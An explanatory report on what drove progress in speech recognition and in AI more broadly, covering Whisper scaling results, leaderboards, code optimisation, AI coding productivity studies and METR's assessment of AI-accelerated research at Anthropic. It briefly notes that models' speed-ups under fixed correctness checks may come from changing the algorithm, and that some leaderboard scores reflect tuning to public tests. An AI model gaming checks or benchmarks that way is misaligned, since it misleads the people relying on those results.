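Progress on LibriSpeech carried over poorly to other speech. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a LibriSpeech-trained version of wav2vec 2.0 that had the same error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test. Whisper was not trained on any of the collections it was tested on.

| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
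| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 tests other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Whisper's lead probably came more from the much greater variety of voices, microphones and rooms in its training data than from its larger size. Its smallest version, with only 39 million weights, had a much worse error rate of 6.7% on clean LibriSpeech, yet on the other tests it was roughly level with the best model trained on LibriSpeech.

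The Switchboard row shows how much the kind of recording matters. Microsoft's 2016 system, trained on 2,000 hours of similar calls, had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, less than half of Whisper's. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft combined several recognisers and the scoring rules differed. Still, a small collection of recordings that match the task can be more useful than a far larger collection of less similar ones.

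### Whisper with less data

Radford and colleagues also trained the medium-sized Whisper model, which has 769 million weights, on random fractions of the training data. The English figures are averages over 12 test sets, and the multilingual figures come from a single collection of read speech in many languages.

| Hours of training speech | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
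| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first doubling of the data cut English errors by 36%, but the last step, a 12.5-fold increase, cut them by only 9%. In the other languages, that last step still cut errors by a fifth, probably because most of those languages had much less speech to begin with.

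Radford and colleagues offer two explanations for the slowdown: the model may have been too small or trained too briefly to make full use of so much speech, or English recognition may have been close to the limit of human accuracy. In a test on 25 recordings, professional transcription services that used no software beat the largest Whisper model by only a fraction of a percentage point. That fits the second explanation, but the sample is small, and systems since 2022 have made clearly fewer errors than Whisper on several English tests.

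### What ten times the data buys

A scaling law predicts how error falls as one input grows. For training data it usually has the form

error = a × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of speech and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. The exponent b sets how fast the error falls. The naval-resources task described earlier, where errors fell with the square root of the training speech, had an exponent of 0.5.

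Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the exponent for neural speech recognisers at Baidu. They trained two different architectures on subsets of about 12,000 hours of speech and counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. For both architectures b was about 0.299. Ten times as much speech therefore divides the error by

10^0.299 ≈ 1.99

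A recogniser that gets 8% of characters wrong after training on 1,000 hours of speech should get about 4% wrong after 10,000 hours. Doubling the data removes about 19% of the errors. If the exponent were 0.5 instead of about 0.3, ten times the data would remove 68% of the errors.

The two architectures had the same exponent b, and Hestness and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields, where a better design lowered a but did not change b. If this holds generally, a better design keeps its percentage lead however much the training data grows. A design that makes 20% fewer errors would then have a data-equivalent gain of 1.25^(1/0.299), or about 2.1.

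If only the amount of data grows, error soon stops falling along the curve, because a small model can learn only so much. In the same experiments, a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at around 860. Mistakes in the transcripts and sounds that nobody could make out also set a minimum error rate that no amount of training can reduce.

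Whisper's results test the law outside the range in which Baidu measured it. Starting from 10.9% at 54,486 hours, an exponent of 0.299 predicts an English error rate of 5.1% at 681,070 hours. The actual rate was 9.9%. This doesn't refute the law, because Baidu measured it on characters and with models that grew along with the data, while this Whisper model stayed the same size. But it does show the danger of forecasting from the exponent alone. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used such curves to project that speech recognition would need 33 times more data to reach the paper's target accuracy for products. If the starting point was Baidu's 12,000 hours, the projected requirement was about 400,000 hours, which Whisper's developers passed three years later.

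Comparing languages gives a similar exponent. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper's error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in the training speech for a language, so b is 0.25 and ten times the data removes about 44% of the errors. But the languages also differ in spelling and in their closeness to English. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 13 open models and found that the amount of training speech in a language explained only about half of the variation in error rates. It concluded that no single scaling law for data could easily cover all languages.

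Variety mattered as much as quantity. Chen and colleagues kept the model at a billion weights and raised the training speech from 11,000 to 180,000 hours, all drawn from the same mixture. Several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, stopped improving long before the total reached 180,000 hours. Adding another 180,000 hours from YouTube, a new kind of source for the model, brought large gains in those languages. More data made results worse in a few languages, such as Cantonese, which the model probably confused with the far more plentiful Mandarin.

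### Larger models on the same speech

Chen and colleagues enlarged their model from 0.25 billion to 18 billion weights without changing the training settings. The average error rate on six English tests fell from 12.1% at 0.25 billion weights to 6.3% at 9 billion, a 36-fold increase in size. The gains shrank as the model grew, and going from 2 billion to 9 billion weights removed only 11% of the errors. The 18-billion-weight model did no better than the 9-billion one on clean LibriSpeech.

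For the 50 languages with the least training speech (under 35 hours each), going from 1 to 9 billion weights lowered the average error rate from 59% to 45%, evidently because a larger model can reuse more of what it learns from other languages. In Chinese and Japanese, where many spellings share one sound, the small models already identified the sounds well, and larger models mostly helped by choosing the right written characters more often.

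Chen and colleagues gave each model about the same computation per transcription, which let smaller models search more widely. The wider search did not make up for the smallest model's size. That model kept ten candidate sentences during its search and had an error rate of 8.3% on the noisier part of LibriSpeech, while the model with 9 billion weights kept only one and had an error rate of 4.5%. But a model less than half the size of the 9-billion-weight model did equally well with two candidates.

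### Recognition in 2026

The Open ASR Leaderboard has separate rankings for short English clips, longer English recordings and five other European languages. Srivastav and colleagues report these average error rates from March 2026.

| System | Short English | Long English | Five other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 3.83% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% | 2.67% |
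| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% | 3.23% |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% | 4.81% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 4.81% |

English looks harder than German or Italian here only because the English test recordings include meetings and earnings calls, while those in the other languages are all of people reading aloud.

Newer systems have since claimed the lead. Modulate (2026), a voice-technology company, announced in July that it ranked first of 88 models for short English and that it trains on more than 500 million hours of audio. That would be over 700 times as much as Whisper's collection, but the figure is the company's own, and the audio may not all be transcribed speech. In a separate ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which uses different recordings, the Chinese company StepFun took first place in September with an error rate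 of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). Whisper Large v3 had 4.2% in the same ranking, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 2.9%. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* notes that Google had not trained Gemini specifically for transcription.

Some recent gains on public tests may not be real. Lebryk, Bezzam and colleagues examined 11 open models in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* and found that high scores on LibriSpeech and on recordings of the European Parliament partly reflect adjustment to those tests. The organisers of the Open ASR Leaderboard responded to this risk by adding recordings that they keep secret. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the secret recordings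 cover scripted and conversational English in several accents, but the headline average still uses only public tests. The organisers later added two more accents, as Bezzam (2026) describes in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

Accuracy drops sharply for speech that is scarce in training collections. Scribe v2 had an error rate of 2.67% on read speech in European languages, but 10.6% on real conversations in 22 languages other than English. It was still the best of 15 commercial models in the conversation test, which Humyn Labs (2026), a seller of speech data, designed and ran. Young children's speech is even harder to recognize. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents a model built with a large new collection of child speech. The model makes about half as many errors as leading open alternatives, but its error rate rises from 5% for children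 aged 12 and over to 31% at ages three and four.

Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) has the widest coverage, introducing open recognisers for more than 1,600 languages with a wav2vec-style encoder. On short English clips, the best of them had an error rate of 8.14% and ranked 53rd, although it beat Whisper on the five other European languages. Nvidia's models show the same trade-off between coverage and English accuracy on a smaller scale. When Parakeet went from English only to 25 languages, its English error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32%.

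### Dividing the gain since 2017

Nobody seems to have run a full swap experiment for this period either, so we can't say what percentage of the progress each cause explains. The best available evidence comes from separate experiments that each changed mainly one thing.

| What changed | Error rate | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: recurrent network to Conformer, 960 hours | 6.8% to 4.3% | 1.6 |
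| Data: 200 times as much speech, medium-sized Whisper | 30.5% to 9.9% | 3.1 |
| Model size: 36 times as many weights, OWLS | 12.1% to 6.3% | 1.9 |

The factor for data is the largest partly because data grew the most. If the gains are spread evenly across tenfold increases, ten times as much speech improved Whisper by a factor of about 1.6, and ten times as many weights improved the OWLS models by about 1.5. The change of architecture therefore improved results roughly as much as one tenfold increase in either. The factors can't be multiplied into a total because the tests and starting points differ, and all of them would be smaller if measured from a better system.

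Whether methods or training data matter more depends on the kind of speech. For clean audiobooks, better methods explain most of the fall in the error rate from 5.3% to 1.4%, since the Conformer achieved most of it with less transcribed speech than Baidu had used. For meetings, telephone calls and unfamiliar accents, larger and more varied training data probably explains more than architecture does. The comparison of Whisper with wav2vec 2.0 is the strongest evidence for this, because the two were equal on audiobooks.

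The causes of progress since Whisper are harder to separate. Cohere's model made 27% fewer errors than Whisper Large v3 on short English clips, but it differs from Whisper in both its training data and its Conformer-type encoder. Nvidia trained Canary without web-scale data, and its average error rate of 6.50% was still lower than that of Whisper Large v3, which suggests that the quantity of training data is no longer decisive for English.

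As in the earlier Switchboard table, hardware has no row of its own. The arithmetic needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the hours of speech processed. A model 36 times larger, trained on 200 times as much speech with the same number of passes over the data, needs about 7,200 times as much arithmetic. Cheaper computing made the increases in data and model size affordable, so a forecaster who counts them as separate causes shouldn't add a share for hardware.

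## What better code and faster coding have contributed

OpenAI published Whisper's weights along with a program that runs them, and other programmers have since written faster programs for the same weights. Comparing these programs gives an unusually direct measure of code optimisation, which makes a fixed model run faster or in less memory with nearly the same output. The effect of faster programming on progress is harder to measure. But AI systems now write much of the code at some companies, and researchers have begun to measure the results.

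### The same Whisper, run faster

Faster-whisper, a popular replacement for OpenAI's program, uses an engine designed for transformers. According to the *faster-whisper* documentation, OpenAI's program took 4 minutes 30 seconds to transcribe 13 minutes of speech on a Tesla V100S, a graphics processor for data centres. The replacement took 54 seconds at the same numerical precision and used less than half as much graphics memory. The real-time factor fell from 0.35 to 0.07, a fivefold speed-up.

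Other tests give different speedups. rlabz's *whisper-large-v3-ct2-float16* reports that the same engine was 8.2 times as fast as another common program for running Whisper, on the same processor and at the same precision, but the test used a single recording in Swahili. In the online discussion *Speed benchmark*, a user called pritam asked for a speed comparison with the original model, and a table there implies a factor of only 2.7. None of these is a controlled study, and the speedup depends on the processor, the recording and how slow the older program was.

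The times in that discussion also form a small experiment in which the code and the model can be swapped separately. Whisper Turbo is a later OpenAI model with far fewer layers in the part that writes out the text. The table gives the time in seconds for each combination of code and model.

| | Whisper Large v3 | Whisper Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program | 143 | 39 |
| faster-whisper | 52 | 19 |

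Changing both made transcription 7.5 times faster. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made, as the Shapley value does, attributes a factor of about 2.4 to the code and 3.2 to the model. The two gains overlap, since the new program only doubles Turbo's speed. This may be because both changes save time in the same part of the work. The figures come from an informal test in an online discussion, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for determining the split.

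Turbo's share doesn't count as code optimisation, and neither does the speed of distilled models, which are smaller networks trained to imitate a larger one. Distilled models have different weights, do less arithmetic on any machine and can give different transcripts. In the same set of tests, a distilled Whisper took half as long as the full model under faster-whisper and made fewer errors (2.4% against 2.9%), which rewriting the program for a fixed model could not have achieved.

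### Fewer bits per weight

Programmers can also store the weights less precisely, a step called quantisation. *TARQ* (2026) reports tests with whisper.cpp, a version of the Whisper program for ordinary computers and phones. The maintainers of whisper.cpp, ggml-org, show it running on an iPhone 13 without an internet connection. *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025) covers three smaller versions of the model. The "threads" in the table are parts of the work that an ordinary processor runs at the same time.

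| Version of Whisper | Bits per weight | Real-time factor before | Real-time factor after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large v3, 16 threads | 16 to 4 | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| Medium, 4 threads | 16 to 4 | 1.81 | 0.76 |
| Small, ordinary processor | 32 to 8 | 0.121 | 0.077 |
| Base | 32 to 8 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 |
| Tiny | 32 to 8 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |

The first row matters most to a user, because going from 16 bits to 4 let the largest Whisper keep up with live speech on that processor, which it could not do before. Its memory use also fell from 3.9 to 1.8 gigabytes, which determines whether it fits on a cheap laptop. In the last two rows, quantisation made the program slower. The times are so short that those tests almost certainly ran on a graphics processor, where a small model gains little from moving less data and the program has to spend time converting the numbers. The documentation of faster-whisper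 shows the same slowdown on a larger scale. On the V100S, going from 16 bits to 8 saved another third of the graphics memory but raised the time from 54 seconds to 59.

The output does not always stay "nearly the same", either. *Quantization for OpenAI's Whisper Models* (2025) reports that quantisation in whisper.cpp cut the delay by 19% and the size of the model by 45% without losing accuracy on audiobooks. In *Quantizing Whisper-small*, 8-bit weights left the Base model's error rate on clear audiobooks at 5.1%, but raised it from 12.9% to 14.7% on noisier ones. In the tests from the discussion that pritam opened, the 8-bit version of Large v3 had an error rate of 4.6% instead of 2.9% and was no faster. A developer who used that version would save memory but lose accuracy.

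### Fuller batches and newer software on the same chips

The speed-ups are smaller when the starting program is already good. MLPerf is a set of industry tests for AI hardware and software, and its September 2025 round had a benchmark based on Whisper Large v3, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). In a later round, the software company Red Hat reported how much each of three changes had contributed. Tuning the batch size, the number of recordings that the processor handles together, raised output by 40%. Arranging the work so that the main processor and the graphics processor no longer waited for each other added 12.8%, and sending the graphics processor its instructions in prepared groups added 6%. If each gain came on top of the one before, the total is

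1.40 × 1.128 × 1.06 ≈ 1.67

Red Hat reported this gain for its own product. The gain is in how much speech a server can process, and a larger batch can make an individual recording wait longer, so it is more useful to a transcription service than to someone dictating.

Nvidia claimed a larger gain in the same round, for the language model DeepSeek-R1. StorageReview reports that the same type of machine produced up to 2.7 times as many words and word fragments per second as it had six months earlier. Nvidia credited software changes such as merging several small operations into one and balancing the work better between chips. The Decoder compares this with AMD's gain in the same tests, which was only slightly larger, at 3.1-fold, though it came from a new generation of chip.

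Such gains end when the code reaches the machine's peak speed, as with Schardl's matrix multiplication. Nvidia's hardware was also fairly new, so part of this gain may have come from programmers learning to use what the chip could already do.

Better code can also speed up training, as it did when Baidu made its recogniser train seven times faster. Anthropic tests each of its new Claude models by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

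Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speed-up as a gain in real training, because its size depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. The 53,000-fold speed-up also depends on its starting point, which was plain Python. Large companies have already tuned the programs they use for their biggest training runs, so those programs have much less room for improvement. Passing the checks also doesn't prove that the method stayed the same, so some of the 52-fold speed-up may come from changes to the algorithm.

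The effect of faster code on accuracy depends on how developers use the time saved. Judging by the OWLS experiments on model size, using a fivefold speed-up to run a model five times as large would remove about a quarter of the errors on average over the range tested, but only about a tenth among the largest models. Neural networks and larger collections of speech each removed a larger share of errors. Code optimisation has done much more to lower the cost of recognition and widen the range of machines that can run it than to improve accuracy.

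### Toolkits and automatic differentiation

Some software speeds up research without making any finished recogniser faster. HTK, a toolkit that researchers at Cambridge University began to develop around 1989, gave laboratories ready-made programs for training and testing hidden Markov models. Kaldi, an open-source toolkit from 2011, came with recipes, scripts that build a complete recogniser from a standard collection of recordings. A student with an idea for one component could change only that component.

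Automatic differentiation did the same for neural networks. To train a network, a program has to know how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Take a network with one weight, 2, which multiplies an input of 3 to give 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (6 − 5)², or 1. By the chain rule of calculus, the error changes by

2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6

for each unit of change in the weight, so training should lower the weight. A real network has millions of weights in many layers. Researchers used to derive the formulas for each new design by hand and then program them, and a mistake could make a good idea look like a bad one. Libraries such as Theano and PyTorch work out the derivatives automatically from the operations that make up the network. The researcher writes only the part that computes the output.

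A swap experiment can't detect what better tools contribute by letting researchers test more ideas. Suppose one idea in ten works, and each success cuts errors by 5%. A group that tests 20 ideas in a year keeps two and ends up with about 10% fewer errors. With better tools it tests 100, keeps ten and ends up with about 40% fewer. Someone who later runs the group's old and new recognisers on the same machine will credit all ten ideas to algorithms. Rebuilding the old recogniser with the new tools wouldn't reveal the tools' contribution, because it would still make the same errors. The tools contributed the eight extra ideas, but measuring that would require knowing which ideas the group would have missed, or reached years later, without them.

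The timing doesn't help much in separating these causes, because Kaldi appeared in 2011, the year deep networks began to beat Gaussian mixtures on telephone speech, and graphics processors were spreading through laboratories at about the same time. Anthropic, a company that sells a tool for writing code, believes that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they see the results.

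### AI that writes the code

Software productivity, the amount of working software a team produces per unit of labour, used to change too slowly for anyone to see its effect on AI research. Coding assistants have changed it quickly. If writing code were the main limit on AI progress, automating it should make AI systems improve faster.

At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without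 AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the largest field study of experienced open-source programmers found that an earlier generation of AI tools had made them 19% slower.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of another company, has better controls. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The firm paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

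In early 2025 an active developer produced an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The firm therefore met its target or came close, depending on the exact measure, but only in the tenth month. Other things at the firm had also changed. Because developers took up AI in different months, He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after taking it up, relative to developers whose use of AI had not changed at the time. Their main estimate from this comparison is that output rose by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI and kept rising as the developer used it more.

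This estimate may be too high or too low. AI use was not randomly assigned, and a productive spell may lead a developer to use more AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues reply that these methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to timing rather than to AI, and so understate a gain that grows with use. The firm was also unusually well suited to AI, so they treat the result as closer to an upper bound than to an average. Output per developer rose by 44% with AI in the firm's newer codebases but by 12% in those from before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

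Developers don't seem to have reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. These figures don't show that the added code was useful.

### From lines of code to finished programs

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They distinguished three generations of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take on a task and work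 alone.

With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions of a program). Part of the gap between 180% and 30% comes from how the effects were counted. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that autonomous agents can't release software directly, so the researchers calculated no effect on releases for them. The fairer comparison excludes those agents from both figures, which leaves 140% more commits and 30% more releases. With interactive agents alone, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

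More new apps appeared in several large app stores from 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study covers mostly public code and infers quality only from downloads and ratings. It leaves out software that companies write for their own use, the kind that matters most inside an AI laboratory.

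Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. Later stages of the work, such as review, testing and release, still need people, and more code is of little use without more of their time. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Zero means not at all, and their estimate is 0.25. To see what that implies, suppose that code X and human effort H at the next stage count equally, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

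Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, and an unlimited amount by 26%. The equal weights are made up, but output would have a ceiling with any weights. In Brooks's arithmetic, eliminating half the effort could double productivity, because programmers would spend the time they saved on the other half. The ceiling is lower here because no programmers move to other work. A company that moved its programmers to reviewing and testing could get more out of the same tools.

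### Who reviews it

The strain shows most clearly in code review. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and most of the extra approvals came without comment.

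The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers withdrew didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss a fault that takes a year to cause trouble, or code that nobody at the firm understands any more.

Projects closer to AI research show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests carried visible signs of AI authorship. This is a minimum, because many developers leave no trace of the tools they use. People typically reviewed a smaller share of these pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed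 the gap, so a few heavy users may account for it. AI-written code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code.

Anthropic describes the same problem internally, saying that human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. The company responded with an automated reviewer. When tested on past code changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's chatbot site.

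### Whether AI research itself has sped up

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, as of September 2026, AI had not doubled the speed of development at the company for any sustained period, by the company's own measurements. Claude had by then been writing most of the company's code for months. People who believe that programming is not the constraint on AI could cite this as strong evidence.

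Six weeks later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a higher estimate after working with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the company's models have improved on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI.

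The two findings are closer than they look. Anthropic tested whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace. METR's central estimate is that the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, with AI causing most but not all of the increase. On that estimate, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of between 1.45 and 1.9, since half of the increase would be a factor of 1.45.

METR's estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. Because the estimated acceleration depends so much on the last few data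 points, it could shrink again as more are added.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of what the researchers had found most informative, and that much of this material was open to several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points, and that the doubling applies to well-specified tasks. METR takes no payment for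 such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, when it told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

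### Why twelve times the output might bring only twice the progress

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If both that figure and METR's 1.9 are roughly right, most of the gain disappeared somewhere between the individual and the finished model. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself cites, shows how this can happen. If a share a of the work becomes s times faster and the other work doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

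1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

With s = 12, a total of 1.9 requires a to be about 0.52. With the fourfold gain from the March poll, a is about 0.63. These results are consistent with AI having sped up a little over half of the work that determines a laboratory's pace. If that share stayed the same, even instant coding would raise the total only to between 2.1 and 2.7. The true share is probably lower, because the calculation attributes all of the acceleration to AI, while METR attributes only part of it.

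METR found that the pace of progress changed a lot and that AI played the main part. It is therefore hard to maintain that engineering was never a constraint, because automating it would then have left the pace almost unchanged. But the evidence doesn't show that code writing alone was responsible. Claude also runs experiments, looks for the causes of failures and suggests what to try next, and METR's estimate covers all of this together.

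Review limits how much of the new code companies can use, but it may not do so for long, because they are automating review too. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion. Everything METR has published is consistent with a bottleneck that slows progress without stopping it.

Computing power is a harder limit to overcome. An engineer with eight times as much code can't run eight times as many large experiments without more processors. METR ruled out computing as the cause of the acceleration, meaning that growth in training computing had not sped up. But training computing was still growing, and the experiments depended on that growth.

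Delay explains part of the September result. He and colleagues studied one firm and, by one of their estimates, the gain was 1.5-fold three months after a developer adopted AI and twofold after nine. The wait is longer in an AI laboratory, because researchers must use new code in experiments and then use the experiments in a training run before any benchmark score changes. Much of the acceleration that METR measured was in models that the public had not seen. Delay can't explain everything, though, because the app stores show no rise in use even though autocomplete tools have been on sale since 2022.

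The gain in productivity also depended partly on hardware. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm in He and colleagues' study increased its spending on one AI coding tool from $42 to $856 a month per developer, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The whole gain still counts as productivity, but the firm achieved it partly by paying for computing to do work its programmers used to do, which it could not have afforded without cheap processors.

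## Estimates of algorithmic progress in today's AI models, and what forecasts take from them

Forecasters often combine hardware and software progress in one quantity, effective compute. This is a model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For example, if developers can now match a two-year-old model with a ninth of its training compute, efficiency has risen ninefold. A training run of 10²⁵ operations today is then equivalent to one of 9 × 10²⁵ operations two years ago.

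Ninefold in two years is threefold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, its doubling time in months is

12 × log 2 / log r

If efficiency triples every year, it doubles about every 7.6 months, so the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves in that time. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, that time falls to about 3.6 months.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research organisation Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing and half from better software. It also estimates that effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, so each half contributes a factor of √10, or about 3.2, a year. But Forethought counts data and fine-tuning as software, along with algorithms and the programs built around a model.

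### Estimates up to 2024

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown, tracks how many operations it takes to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 that number had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to image-recognition systems and found faster progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 2.5, with an 80% interval from about 1.8 to 6.0. Systems that could transform the economy may improve at a different pace from image recognition, so the tool lets users adjust the rate.

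*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied a similar method to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that efficiency had doubled about every eight months, rising roughly 22,000-fold. In its statistical model, software quality depended only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods and data. Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes in an Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this could be a serious flaw. Parker Whitfill had argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

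### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Long-run comparisons are difficult because models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assumed that a model of capability C, tested on a benchmark of difficulty D, gets a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

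where α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The scale starts from WinoGrande, an easy reading test with a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should get 93%. WinoGrande therefore barely distinguishes the two models, but harder benchmarks can.

To find the part of the improvement that computing doesn't explain, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute F:

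C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from more computing and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

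The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Model family | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

Extra computing improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so methods account for more of the overall improvement in the calculation. Ho and colleagues distrust that result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1 to 50. The estimate can't be much more precise because it rests on three families of four models each.

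Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of that rise. This is close to Forethought's assumption.

### Catching up with the leaders

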